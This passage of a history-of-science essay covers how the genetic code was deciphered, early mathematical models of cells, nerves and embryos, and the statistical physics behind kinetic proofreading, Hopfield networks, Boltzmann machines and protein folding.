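On 27 May 1961 Matthaei added an RNA made entirely of U's to twenty tubes of cell extract. Each tube contained a different radioactive amino acid, so radioactivity in the new protein would show which one the extract was using (Sharrer, *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*). The tube with phenylalanine produced radioactive protein. The chain of U's had produced a chain of phenylalanine, so if the code used triplets, UUU stood for phenylalanine.

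In a comma-free code UUU has to be nonsense, so an RNA made only of U's should produce no protein. In his Nobel lecture of December 1962, reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?*, Crick considered whether an extract in a test tube might behave differently from a living cell. He thought it most unlikely that the system was a complete artefact, because it needed the same components as normal protein synthesis and the same substances blocked it. By then another group had found that a chain of A's produces a chain of lysine, a different amino acid. Crick used such results to reject several other families of codes, including the combination code.

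A chain of U's reads the same wherever the cell starts, so Nirenberg and Matthaei didn't need to know how the cell finds where to start. For the same reason, their experiment couldn't show how many U's make up a group.

### Reading in threes

Crick, Brenner, Leslie Barnett and Richard Watts-Tobin answered that question in the same year with phage T4, one of the seven viruses in Delbrück's agreement. They used rII, a pair of neighbouring genes that Seymour Benzer had mapped in great detail. Phages with a broken rII gene can multiply in strain B of *E. coli* but not in strain K12. A researcher can therefore spread mutant phages on K12 and look for the rare plaque made by a phage whose gene works again. The method could detect one working phage among a hundred million broken ones.

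Proflavin, a flat molecule that slips between the bases of DNA, causes mutations that nearly always disable the gene completely. The team inferred that it adds or removes bases. If the cell reads from a fixed starting point in threes, one extra base should shift every later triplet. A sentence of three-letter words shows the effect:

| Change | Result when read in threes |
|---|---|
| none | THE OLD MAN HAD ONE RED HAT |
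| one letter added | THE XOL DMA NHA DON ERE DHA T |
| one added, one removed | THE XOL DMA NAD ONE RED HAT |
| two added | THE XOL DXM ANH ADO NER EDH AT |
| three added | THE XOL DXM ANX HAD ONE RED HAT |

The team started with one mutant, arbitrarily called it "plus", and searched for second mutations that made the gene work again. They called these "minus" and used them to find more plus mutations. They combined mutations in one gene by letting two phages with different mutations infect the same cell and exchange DNA. A gene with one plus and one minus usually worked if the two were close together. Genes with two pluses or two minuses never worked, but those with three of either did. When sceptics asked about larger numbers, the group found that genes with four or five pluses failed and those with six worked.

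The experiment depended on the first part of the second rII gene, which happens to tolerate the wrong amino acids that result from the garbled words between the mutations. Those words still had to code for some amino acids. In a comma-free code, every out-of-step triplet codes for none, so a plus could never have rescued a minus. The genetic evidence therefore counted against the comma-free code independently of Nirenberg and Matthaei's result. It also supported the idea Crick and his colleagues had set aside in 1956, that the cell starts at one place and counts.

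The argument had a gap that nobody could have seen in 1961. Losick (2025), in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*, points out that when researchers sequenced some of the old mutants in the 1980s, one important "minus" turned out to be two added bases, not one removed. In a celebrated triple mutant, the team had combined it with two single-base deletions, and

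+2 − 1 − 1 = 0

With no net change in length, the gene would have worked whether the cell reads in threes, fours or fives. But the same mutant also worked when the team combined it with a "plus" that sequencing showed to be one added base. That made three extra bases (2 + 1), which restore the reading only if the code uses threes. So the conclusion was right, although its most famous evidence was partly weaker than it looked. Brenner later called the theory a "house of cards" because its assumptions all depended on each other. It held up because the team had tested many combinations of mutants, and the accidental flaw in one set didn't affect the rest.

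### The table

The frameshift experiment, as biologists now call it, showed how many bases code for an amino acid, but not which bases code for which amino acid. Biochemists worked that out over the next five years. They first used RNAs with two or more bases in random order. If an RNA contains five U's for every C, each triplet with two U's and one C should occur a fifth as often as UUU. An amino acid that entered the protein about a fifth as often as phenylalanine therefore probably had a triplet with that composition. The method couldn't show whether that triplet was UUC, UCU or CUU.

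In 1964 Nirenberg and Philip Leder found that a single RNA triplet is enough to make the matching transfer RNA stick to a ribosome, the particle on which cells assemble proteins. This let them test triplets one at a time. Har Gobind Khorana's group made long RNAs with known sequences. By 1966 the table matching triplets to amino acids was essentially complete. Of the 64 triplets, 61 stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a protein. Most amino acids have between two and six triplets.

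Crick had considered this kind of redundancy by 1955, when his note for the Tie Club, *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis*, introduced the term "degenerate" for a code in which several triplets can stand for one amino acid. Goldstein thinks he nevertheless clung to schemes that gave exactly twenty words. Goldstein also recounts that Crick's ten-year-old son had once made up a cipher that used several symbols for each common letter, and that Crick and a mathematician friend gave up on it after two days.

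The theorists still contributed much. The historian Horace Judson, quoted in History of Information's *George Gamow Conceives the Idea of a Genetic Code*, reports that Crick often said Gamow's scheme was decisive for him because it made him think hard about coding. Brenner's proof ruled out a class of wrong answers, and without the idea of reading in groups from a fixed point, nobody would have thought of combining three mutants. Each of these theories gave experimenters something to look for in sequences or phages, and the results could have contradicted it. The match with the twenty amino acids offered no such test. It persuaded people for about four years but probably did little harm, because its inventors were not firmly committed to it and the experiments came soon.

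It may also have been a mistake to expect anyone to deduce the code. In his Nobel lecture, Crick warned that historical accidents might have determined how the triplets were grouped, in which case it made little sense to guess the groupings. By 1968 he was arguing that early organisms used only a few amino acids and added others when they gave an advantage, until the code froze in its present form. Later research suggests that the arrangement isn't entirely accidental. Biologists noticed only after they had the table that similar triplets tend to stand for chemically similar amino acids, which limits the damage when a cell misreads a base.

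## Mathematical models of cells, nerves and embryos, 1934 to 2014

The theorists of the genetic code worked with letters and whole numbers, but others used differential equations, which describe how fast quantities change. Nicolas Rashevsky, a theoretical physicist, used them to model cell division. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, physiologists who used physical methods, modelled nerve signals, and Alan Turing, a mathematician, modelled the growth of embryos. Hodgkin and Huxley had the most success. Biologists largely ignored Rashevsky, and Turing was wrong about some of the patterns people hoped he had explained and apparently right about others.

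### Rashevsky's spherical cell

Rashevsky took his doctorate in Kiev in 1919 and emigrated after fighting on the losing side in the Russian Civil War. In the 1920s he worked for Westinghouse in Pittsburgh, where he studied the conditions under which a growing droplet splits in two. *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics* (Abraham 2004) recounts that Rashevsky once asked a biologist at a social occasion whether cells divide in the same way. The biologist replied that nobody knew and nobody could know, because this was biology, and Rashevsky took the answer as a challenge.

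He imagined a cell as a sphere of radius r that takes in a food substance through its surface and uses it up inside. If the concentration of the substance is c₀ outside and c inside, then

inflow = 4πr²h(c₀ − c)

consumption = (4/3)πr³qc

where h says how easily the substance enters and q how fast the cell uses it. When the two balance,

c = c₀/(1 + qr/3h)

so a bigger cell has a lower concentration inside, because its volume has grown faster than its surface. Rashevsky argued that these differences in concentration produce forces on the cell. Surface tension works against division, since two equal spheres have 26% more surface than one sphere of the same total volume. In a small cell surface tension wins, and a slightly distorted cell becomes round again. Above a critical size the other forces win, and the distortion grows until the cell divides.

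Like Rashevsky, the physiologist Ralph Lillie treated the cell as a droplet, but he tested the idea by putting sea urchin eggs in diluted seawater at different stages of division and counting how many burst. Rashevsky did almost no laboratory work. When he presented his theory at Cold Spring Harbor in 1934, the geneticist Charles Davenport objected that most cells aren't spherical. Rashevsky generally answered such objections by saying that physicists always begin with oversimplified cases, even ones that may have "no counterpart in reality", and add the complications later.

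He returned in 1936 with a theory of nerves. It assumes that an electric current I changes the amounts of an excitatory factor e and an inhibitory factor i, which otherwise drift back to their resting values e₀ and i₀:

de/dt = KI − k(e − e₀)

di/dt = MI − m(i − i₀)

The nerve fires when e exceeds i. If i changes slowly, a current has to last for a time t given by

kt = ln[KI/(KI − k(i₀ − e₀))]

A weaker current therefore has to last longer, and below a certain strength it never works. Real nerves behave roughly like this. But Henry Blair had already published the same formula, as Rashevsky acknowledged, so a good fit to the data was no evidence for Rashevsky's two factors in particular. Rashevsky never said what substances they were, and nobody could measure them. The physiologist Harry Grundfest pointed out at the meeting that a constant in Rashevsky's formula for the speed of a nerve impulse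 would vary with the type of stimulus and the experimental set-up.

### A school without a laboratory

Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had funded Rashevsky's work since 1934. One of the first scientists he consulted, W. J. V. Osterhout, thought Rashevsky ignorant of biology but worth supporting if he worked with a competent biologist. In 1936 Weaver consulted the Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang, who noticed that Rashevsky's calculations kept reaching points where several assumptions were possible, and that Rashevsky increasingly chose whichever made the mathematics simplest. This criticism is more serious than Davenport's, because a theorist can later replace a sphere with an egg shape, but after a dozen choices made for convenience it's hard to say how the result relates to a cell.

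Rashevsky moved to the University of Chicago and gathered a group of students. Anton Carlson, the head of physiology there, reportedly asked him where his apparatus was, and got the reply "What apparatus? I am a mathematical biologist". Biological journals had few readers who could follow the group's papers, so in 1939 Rashevsky founded the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics* and edited it himself. This gave the group somewhere to publish, but also spared it the criticism of outside referees. His own papers came to cover the locomotion of snakes, the sizes of cities and the interaction of social classes. His former student Alvin Weinberg thought he covered so much that he could hardly bring any of his models to a crucial test.

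Rashevsky's group shrank from about eight members to three in the mid-1950s. The university blamed its budget, though politics probably contributed, since Rashevsky had refused to dismiss colleagues accused of Communist sympathies. But by then scientists had been complaining for twenty years that the work lacked contact with experiment.

Abraham thinks more successful mathematical biologists differed from Rashevsky mainly in that their theories made predictions. Vito Volterra, for example, borrowed from the physics of gases to describe predators and prey. He assumed that they meet at random, like molecules, so the number of meetings is proportional to the product of the two populations. This assumption is about as crude as treating a cell as a sphere, but people could test his model by counting fish, and Volterra rejected models that nobody could check against data.

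### The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

In 1943, Rashevsky's journal published the best-known idea from his circle, a model neuron invented by Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young self-taught logician who had attended Rashevsky's seminars. The neuron is either on or off. It switches on if the number of active inputs reaches a threshold, unless an inhibitory input is active. With two inputs, it switches on only if both are active when the threshold is two, and if either is active when the threshold is one. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these neurons can carry out any operation of elementary logic.

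Hoffmann (2018) argues in *The Dawn of Mathematical Biology* that Rashevsky's efforts were vital to this work. Rashevsky had at least made it respectable, in one place, to define an idealised nerve cell and work out what followed. The model is very crude biologically, because real neurons vary their firing rates and aren't synchronised. It was important despite this because engineers could build units like these. With adjustable weights on their inputs, they became the ancestors of the units in today's neural networks and in the networks the physicist John Hopfield studied in the 1980s.

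### The squid's nerve fibre

Hodgkin and Huxley studied the squid's giant axon. An axon is the long fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals. The signal, called an action potential, is a brief reversal of the voltage across the fibre's membrane that travels along the fibre. Most axons are far too thin to work inside, but the squid's giant axon is about half a millimetre across, wide enough to take a long wire electrode.

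During an action potential the voltage changes the flow of ions through the membrane, and the flow changes the voltage, so it is hard to tell what causes what. The voltage clamp breaks this loop with an electronic circuit that holds the voltage at a chosen value and records how much current that takes. Kenneth Cole, an American trained as a physicist, pioneered the technique. Hodgkin and Huxley used the clamp and also replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline, which hardly passes through the membrane. The remaining current was mostly potassium, and subtracting it from the current in normal seawater gave them the sodium current.

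Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, put the pieces together as

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

I is the total current through a patch of membrane, and V is the voltage across it, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium, and by a small leak of other ions. Each is a conductance (how easily the ions get through) multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage at which that current would stop.

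The numbers n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and say how far the paths through the membrane are open. Each changes according to an equation such as

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β depend only on the voltage. When the voltage moves far enough from rest, m rises quickly and sodium rushes in, which pushes the voltage further. Then h falls and shuts the sodium path, while n rises slowly and lets potassium out, which restores the resting voltage.

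Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power of n because the potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. If n rises towards 1 with a time constant τ, n⁴ reaches only 0.01% of its final value after a tenth of τ, then 16% after τ and 82% after 3τ. They remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the complication.

These equations are similar in form to Rashevsky's, which also had two opposing processes that drift towards a resting value. Unlike him, Hodgkin and Huxley fitted each term to a separate measurement. The Physiological Society's *A companion guide to the Hodgkin Huxley papers* (2022) follows the same order, taking the potassium current, the leak and the shutting of the sodium path one at a time. Hodgkin and Huxley took all of the model's constants from clamped axons, which produce no action potentials,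 and did not change them afterwards. Because the model has many constants, a good fit would mean little if they had adjusted them to reproduce an action potential.

They could then calculate how fast a signal should travel. They guessed a speed and worked through the equations in tiny time steps. If the guess was too low or too high, the voltage went towards plus or minus infinity. It returned to its resting value only if the guess was right. Huxley did the calculations on a hand-cranked machine. The answer was 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the 21.2 they had measured in that axon.

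The same equations gave roughly the right threshold for firing (about 6 millivolts, against 8 in the experiments) and the right length for the pause before an axon can fire again. They also reproduced an odd effect in which an axon fires when a current that has been holding it back stops. But the calculated peaks were too sharp, which Hodgkin and Huxley traced to the potassium current starting too early. The calculated exchange of potassium was also too large, for which they had no satisfactory explanation.

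Hodgkin and Huxley were careful about what the agreement between their equations and the data proved. They had first thought that a charged carrier molecule moves sodium across the membrane. This fitted some early data but also implied a large outward current at the start, and the voltage clamp detected none. Having had to give up one plausible mechanism, they warned that quite different equations might have fitted equally well, and that their success was "no evidence in favour of" the mechanism they now had in mind. Fine and colleagues make the same point about today's machine-learning models of cells, which can predict a response correctly from statistical regularities that don't reflect its cause.

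The mechanism was partly right. n⁴ can be read to mean that potassium passes only when four similar particles are all in position, and biologists later found that the potassium channel is a protein with four matching parts, each of which responds to voltage. This was to some extent luck, since Hodgkin and Huxley chose the number four partly for convenience. In 1990 the successor to Rashevsky's journal reprinted their paper.

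### Turing's chemical patterns

An embryo starts as a fairly uniform ball of cells and develops stripes, spots, fingers or tentacles. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), Turing, better known for his theory of computation, asked how chemistry alone could produce a pattern where there was none. Rashevsky's *An approach to the mathematical biophysics of biological self-regulation* (1940) had already shown that diffusion could give a perfectly round cell two different ends, if a substance affects how easily the membrane lets it through. Turing's mechanism was more general and could produce repeating patterns.

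His proposal is surprising because diffusion normally evens things out, as when ink spreads through water. The version that Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt made popular in 1972 has two substances. The activator stimulates production of itself and of an inhibitor, which suppresses the activator and spreads faster. If one spot happens to have slightly more activator than its surroundings, it makes more of both substances. Much of the inhibitor spreads away, leaving too little to stop the growth at the spot, while the surroundings receive more inhibitor than activator. The peak in activator grows, and no other peak can form close to it.

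A small example shows how the speed of diffusion decides the outcome. Let u and v be the amounts by which the activator and the inhibitor differ from their uniform levels:

∂u/∂t = u − 2v + D_u ∂²u/∂x²

∂v/∂t = 2u − 3v + D_v ∂²v/∂x²

Here x is position, and D_u and D_v are the diffusion rates of the two substances. Without diffusion, a disturbance dies out if two conditions hold. The sum of the substances' effects on themselves must be negative, and here it is 1 − 3 = −2. The product of those effects, minus the product of the substances' effects on each other, must be positive, and here it is (1)(−3) − (−2)(2) = 1. The uniform state is therefore stable without diffusion.

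Now consider a ripple of wavelength 2π/k. Diffusion flattens it, which subtracts D_u k² from the first self-effect and D_v k² from the second. The sum stays negative, but the second condition becomes

(1 − D_u k²)(−3 − D_v k²) + 4 > 0

With k² = 0.4 and D_u = 1, if the inhibitor diffuses as fast as the activator, the left side is 0.6 × (−3.4) + 4 = 1.96 and the ripple dies out. If the inhibitor diffuses twenty times as fast, the left side is 0.6 × (−11) + 4 = −2.6 and the ripple grows. With these reaction rates, a pattern can form only if the inhibitor diffuses more than nine times as fast as the activator. When it diffuses twenty times as fast, ripples between about 7 and 25 units long grow and all others fade, so the chemistry sets the spacing of the pattern.

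Turing had no particular chemicals in mind. He called his model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification", and hoped it kept the most important features.

### Seven stripes in a fly

The fruit fly seemed an ideal case for Turing's theory. About three hours after fertilisation, a gene called *even-skipped* is active in seven neat stripes around the embryo, which help lay out the body's segments. Several theorists, including Stuart Kauffman, proposed that mechanisms like Turing's divide up the embryo.

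In the late 1980s geneticists found that the fly builds the stripes largely one by one. The gene has separate control regions nearby, which are stretches of DNA where proteins attach and switch the gene on or off. One region makes the second stripe. Two proteins plentiful in the front half of the embryo switch the gene on there, a third switches it off in front of the stripe, and a fourth switches it off behind. When researchers attached this region to a marker gene, the marker appeared in a single stripe. Other regions, which respond to different combinations of proteins, make the first and fifth stripes, and two more make a pair of stripes each. The developmental biologist Michael Akam titled his 1989 commentary in *Nature* "Making stripes inelegantly".

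Evolution works by altering what is already there, which François Jacob had compared in 1977 to the work of a tinkerer. It can therefore produce seven identical stripes with five separate switches, a design an engineer would be unlikely to choose. A control region that adds or sharpens one stripe can spread if it helps the fly, even if a single rule could have produced all seven. Separate switches also have an advantage over Turing's mechanism, which fixes the distance between stripes. In its simple form, that mechanism should give a longer embryo more stripes, but fly embryos of different lengths nearly always have seven.

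### Fish, fingers and the choice of simplification

Turing's idea had more success in fish. In 1995 Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai found that in one species of angelfish, new stripes appeared between the old ones as the fish grew, so the spacing stayed about the same, as Turing's mechanism requires. Later research on zebrafish suggested that pigment cells do much of their signalling by direct contact, so Turing's mathematics may apply even without the freely diffusing chemicals he proposed.

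The evidence on fingers came later. In 2012 Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues bred mice without the gene *Gli3*, whose absence causes extra digits, and removed copies of certain *Hox* genes. The more copies they removed, the more digits the paws developed, and the digits were thinner and closer together, as if the wavelength of a pattern had shortened. In 2014 Jelena Raspopovic and colleagues identified two signalling systems, Bmp and Wnt, and Sox9, a protein that marks where digits will form, as the likely components of Turing's mechanism in the limb. Their simulation reproduced the normal pattern and the changes they saw when they blocked the signals with drugs. It also needed gradients across the limb to line the digits up properly, so even here Turing's mechanism doesn't work alone.

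Good and bad models both left things out. Hodgkin and Huxley treated the membrane as a perfect capacitor, which it isn't, but they could identify which part of the calculated curve this made inaccurate. They could also leave out what the membrane is made of, because they had measured how it behaves. Such an omission is harmless as long as the measurements already include the effect of whatever the model leaves out.

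Rashevsky's assumption that the cell is a sphere was probably harmless too. His model failed because it assumed that the forces of diffusion divide the cell. Since the 1880s biologists had watched cells separate their chromosomes with a spindle of fibres before dividing, and his model had no spindle. A fertilised egg also divides repeatedly without growing, so its cells get smaller each time, which is hard to reconcile with a critical size that a cell must reach before dividing. Animal cells divide by tightening a ring of protein filaments around the middle, although a droplet can split without such machinery.

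The theorists who applied Turing's idea to flies made a similar mistake, though with better reason. They assumed that a repeating pattern has a single repeating cause, which seems roughly true of fingers but is false of the fly's stripes. They could not have worked out which case they had from the equations or the finished pattern, but geneticists could by interfering with the pattern. Removing one control region from the fly mainly affects one or two stripes, whereas removing *Hox* genes from the mouse changes the spacing of all the digits.

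## Statistical physics of neural networks and proteins, 1974 to 2024

Statistical physics derives the bulk behaviour of a system from the statistics of its many parts. From the 1970s physicists applied it to networks of nerve cells and to protein folding, which have far too many possible states to list. John Hopfield, an American physicist who had shared a major prize in 1969 for work on solids, became the best known of them. His first success in biology was on a narrower problem, how accurately cells make proteins.

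### Checking twice

Before a cell can build a protein, enzymes have to attach each amino acid to the right transfer RNA. Isoleucine and valine are a difficult pair, because valine is almost the same shape and only slightly smaller. It fits the enzyme's pocket for isoleucine, though less tightly. If the difference in binding energy is ΔG, the lowest error rate that a single check can achieve is

f = e^(−ΔG/kT)

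With a difference of 4.6 kT, for example, f is 1/100. The ribosome has a similar problem when it matches transfer RNAs to triplets. *Many will enter, few will win* puts the ribosome's expected error rate without further checks at more than 5%. At 5%, only about one in five million chains of 300 amino acids would be error-free. The rate has to be below about 0.2% for half of such chains to be error-free.

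In *Kinetic proofreading* (1974), Hopfield proposed that cells use the same small difference twice. The enzyme picks up amino acids, and most of the wrong ones fall off. It then uses energy, typically by splitting ATP, the cell's fuel, to move whatever is left into a new state. From there an amino acid can either go on to the product or fall off by a separate route, and the wrong ones again fall off more readily. Suppose 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong molecules arrive and f is 1/100. About 100 wrong ones pass the first check and about one passes the second, so the error rate falls from f to about f², or 1 in 10,000.

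The energy makes the middle step practically irreversible. Without it, molecules could come in by the second exit as easily as they leave, and so avoid the first check. Proofreading also wastes some correct molecules. If a check can improve accuracy by a factor of d at most, and a fraction p of the right molecules pass it, the actual improvement is

A = d − (d − 1)p

If a check can improve accuracy by at most a factor of d = 100, one that passes 90% of the right molecules improves it only about 11-fold, and one that passes half of them improves it about 50-fold. Pavlov, Liljas and Ehrenberg (2017) point out in *A recent intermezzo at the Ribosome Club* that a cell achieving the full factor of d would make no protein at all.

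The theory predicted that an enzyme that proofreads should use many more ATPs per finished product on the wrong amino acid, while one that never discards anything after spending energy should use one ATP per product for any amino acid. Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976), in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*, tested this on the isoleucine enzyme. Because the enzyme also strips amino acids from finished transfer RNAs, which would have distorted the count, they added a protein that binds and protects the finished product. The enzyme used 1.5 ATPs for each isoleucine it attached and 270 for each valine, the wrong amino acid. The second check therefore improved accuracy by a factor of 270/1.5 = 180. Other researchers had measured a factor of about 100 for the first check, which gives an overall error rate of about 1 in 18,000.

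A difference that large is as hard to explain away as Luria's jackpots. The opposite result would have been less conclusive, because Hopfield's 1980 paper *The energy relay* described another proofreading scheme that would show none of the usual signs. The French biologist Jacques Ninio had proposed the principle independently, so its discovery didn't depend on one physicist.

Researchers have since applied the idea of kinetic proofreading well beyond protein synthesis. Immune cells called T cells seem to use it to tell foreign molecules from the body's own, by responding only to those that stay attached long enough. This was hard to test because changing how long a molecule binds usually changes other things too. Tischer and Weiner (2019) solved this problem in *Light-based tuning of ligand half-life supports kinetic proofreading model* by using an artificial receptor whose binding time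 they could adjust with light, and they found direct evidence of proofreading. *Optogenetic control shows that kinetic proofreading regulates the activity* reports the same conclusion for the natural receptor.

In his lecture slides *Physics is a point of view* (2025), Hopfield credits the 1974 paper with turning his attention from the structure of molecules to what networks of reactions do, and the next network he studied was made of neurons.

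### Memory as a landscape

People can often recall a whole memory from a fragment of it. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a journal reference recalled from only the year and a misspelt author's name. Hopfield wanted a network that would settle into the right item from such a fragment, without needing the item's address as an ordinary computer memory does.

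His units are on or off, like those of McCulloch and Pitts. It is simplest to write the two states as s = +1 and s = −1, although Hopfield used 1 and 0. Every unit connects to every other, and the connection has the same strength in both directions, so w_ij = w_ji. One at a time, in random order, each unit adds up its inputs

h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j

and switches to +1 if the sum is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Hopfield then defined an energy for the whole network:

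E = −Σ_{i<j} w_ij s_i s_j

A pair of units lowers the energy E when their states agree with the sign of their connection. When a unit changes by Δs_i, the energy changes by −Δs_i h_i. The unit always moves in the direction of h_i, so the energy can only go down. Because the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually stop at one where no single switch lowers the energy.

To store a pattern, the network strengthens the connections between units that have the same state in it and weakens the connections between units that differ. For four units and the pattern (+, +, −, −), the connections between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4 become +1, and the other four become −1. Each of the six pairs then contributes −1 to the pattern's energy, for a total of −6. If the network starts with an error in the second unit, at (+, −, −, −), its energy is 0. The second unit receives an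 input of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and switches to +, which restores the pattern. To store several patterns, the network adds up the connections for each, and every pattern becomes a local minimum of the same energy function.

Hopfield's equations came from the physics of magnetism. In a magnetic material, each atom acts as a tiny magnet that points up or down and influences others. In a spin glass, some pairs of atoms favour pointing the same way and others favour opposite ways, so no arrangement satisfies every pair, and the material has a great many low-energy states. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025), nobody found a practical use for spin glasses. William Little and Shun-ichi Amari, among others, had already used magnets as models of neural networks in the 1970s, but Hopfield's energy function made it obvious why the network settles into a stable state,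 and it let physicists apply methods they already had.

### How many memories fit

Stored patterns interfere with one another. If a network of N units stores p random patterns and is in one of them, each unit receives a correct signal of size 1 (after dividing by N) plus noise from the other patterns, typically of size √(p/N). The noise outweighs the signal in about four units in a million at p/N = 0.05, and in about 3,600 in a million at p/N = 0.138. Each unit that switches wrongly then adds to the noise for the rest.

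Hopfield simulated this with 100 units. The network recalled five patterns almost perfectly, but with fifteen, about half the memories drifted to states quite different from the stored ones. He estimated the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated the limit with a method developed for spin glasses and found 0.138. Up to that limit, the errors stop spreading, and a recalled memory has at most about 1.5% of its units wrong. Beyond it, the valleys near the stored patterns disappear suddenly.

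Amit and colleagues' limit of about 0.138N patterns allows a few errors in recall, which explains its apparent conflict with the lower limit of about N/(2 ln N) that others had found for perfect recall. For 1,000 units, the two limits are about 138 and 72 patterns. Amit and colleagues noted that their method gives an impossible negative entropy at zero temperature, so the true limit might be slightly higher. Mathematicians later proved that capacity does grow in proportion to N, though with constants smaller than 0.138.

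The calculation assumes an extremely large network, symmetric connections between all units, and patterns that are random, unrelated and half active. Hopfield hoped that the network's behaviour would depend little on such details, just as sound travels through a gas under any reasonable force between its molecules. He tested some of these details. When he kept only one direction of each connection, the network made more errors but still recalled its memories. When he reduced every connection to +1 or −1, it held about a third fewer memories. Similarity between patterns, which is common in real memories, caused more trouble. Two patterns that differed in only 10 of 100 units often merged into one.

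Brain activity is also much sparser than the model assumes. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) cites an estimate that about 1% of neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for remembering, are active in a given memory. Misha Tsodyks and Mikhail Feigelman showed in 1988 that a network with a suitable learning rule can store far more patterns when they are sparse, though each contains less information. So Hopfield was right that recall survives many changes to the model, but those changes can alter the storage limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron.

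### From brains to Boltzmann machines

Neuroscientists kept the idea that feedback between neurons can hold a network in a stable state, which they call an attractor. They dropped the symmetric wiring and the assumption that one neuron can excite some targets and inhibit others, which real neurons seldom do. Some of the best evidence for attractors comes from the fruit fly's sense of direction. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a patch of activity that moves around a ring of brain tissue as the fly turns and persists in the dark. Two years later Jayaraman's group used light to create a second patch, and the original one vanished, as expected if the neurons compete to hold a single stable state. However, the ring stores a direction rather than separate memories, and the evidence that human memory works like Hopfield's network is much less direct.

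The model had a more visible effect on computer science. Between 1983 and 1985 Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues made the units switch at random, with probabilities that depend on the energy. After running for a while, the network is in state s with probability

P(s) ∝ e^(−E(s)/T)

where T plays the role of temperature. This is the formula that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had used for gases, so they named the network a Boltzmann machine. It also has hidden units, which don't correspond to any part of the data and can represent regularities in it. To train the machine, one compares how often two units agree when the network is seeing data with how often they agree when it runs freely, and adjusts their connection by the difference:

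Δw_ij ∝ ⟨s_i s_j⟩_data − ⟨s_i s_j⟩_free

Eventually the network produces new examples that resemble the data. Every adjustment requires long simulations to measure both averages, so the original machine was of little practical use. A restricted version, with connections only between hidden and visible units, was much faster. In the 2000s Hinton used it to prepare networks with many layers for training, though most researchers had thought such networks impractical to train.

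Hopfield and Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' prize announcement, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), describes their methods as the foundation of today's machine learning. But the Academy's longer account, *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), notes that other methods later replaced Hinton's preparatory training without any loss of performance. Modern networks learn by backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each weight affects the error. Hinton helped popularize it in 1986, but it owes little to the physics of magnets. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, considers modern deep learning networks "only loosely connected" to Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines.

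Hinton wasn't a physicist. He had studied experimental psychology and then AI, although *Moving boundaries* (2024) points out that his doctoral adviser was a theoretical chemist. As with molecular biology, a history centered on physicists would leave out much of what mattered. Still, Hopfield's paper attracted many researchers to neural networks when most AI researchers had abandoned them, and the restricted Boltzmann machine helped show that deep networks could be trained.

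### Why proteins can fold

Peter Wolynes and other theorists used spin glasses to study proteins as well. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen had unfolded an enzyme with chemicals and found that it recovered its shape and activity once he removed them. The amino acid sequence was therefore enough to determine the structure, at least for that protein.

Cyrus Levinthal, a physicist who had become a molecular biologist, pointed out in 1969 that a protein can't find its structure by trying every possibility. If each of 100 links in the chain can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible arrangements. Trying them all at a hundred billion per second would take more than 10²⁹ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. The argument became known as Levinthal's paradox, although Levinthal simply concluded that the search isn't random.

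In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi showed how little guidance the chain needs. Suppose that each wrong position costs an energy U. The chance that a given link is right is then

1/(1 + 2e^(−U/kT))

With no energy penalty for wrong positions, the chance that a given link is right is 1/3. If the penalty U is only 2 kT, that chance rises to 0.79, and the chance that all 100 links are right at once is 0.79¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 25 billion. At the same speed as before, the chain now reaches its structure in about a second. In real proteins, whether one link is in a good position depends on others, but the calculation shows that a small bias is enough to remove the paradox.

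In 1987, Joseph Bryngelson and Wolynes had suggested where such a bias could come from. In a random chain of amino acids, some attractions conflict with others, as they do in a spin glass, so the chain would get stuck in one of many unrelated low-energy shapes. They proposed that evolution has selected sequences in which most of the attractions favor the same structure. The energy landscape then looks like a rough funnel, with the many loose arrangements at the top. As the chain gets closer to its final structure, its energy falls and fewer arrangements remain. Molecules can take different routes down and still reach the same structure.

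This theory explained why folding is fast and why most single mutations don't change a protein's overall shape. It also fitted a 1998 finding by Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker that small proteins fold faster if the amino acids that touch in the final structure are close together along the chain. This is presumably because the chain loses less freedom when it brings them together.

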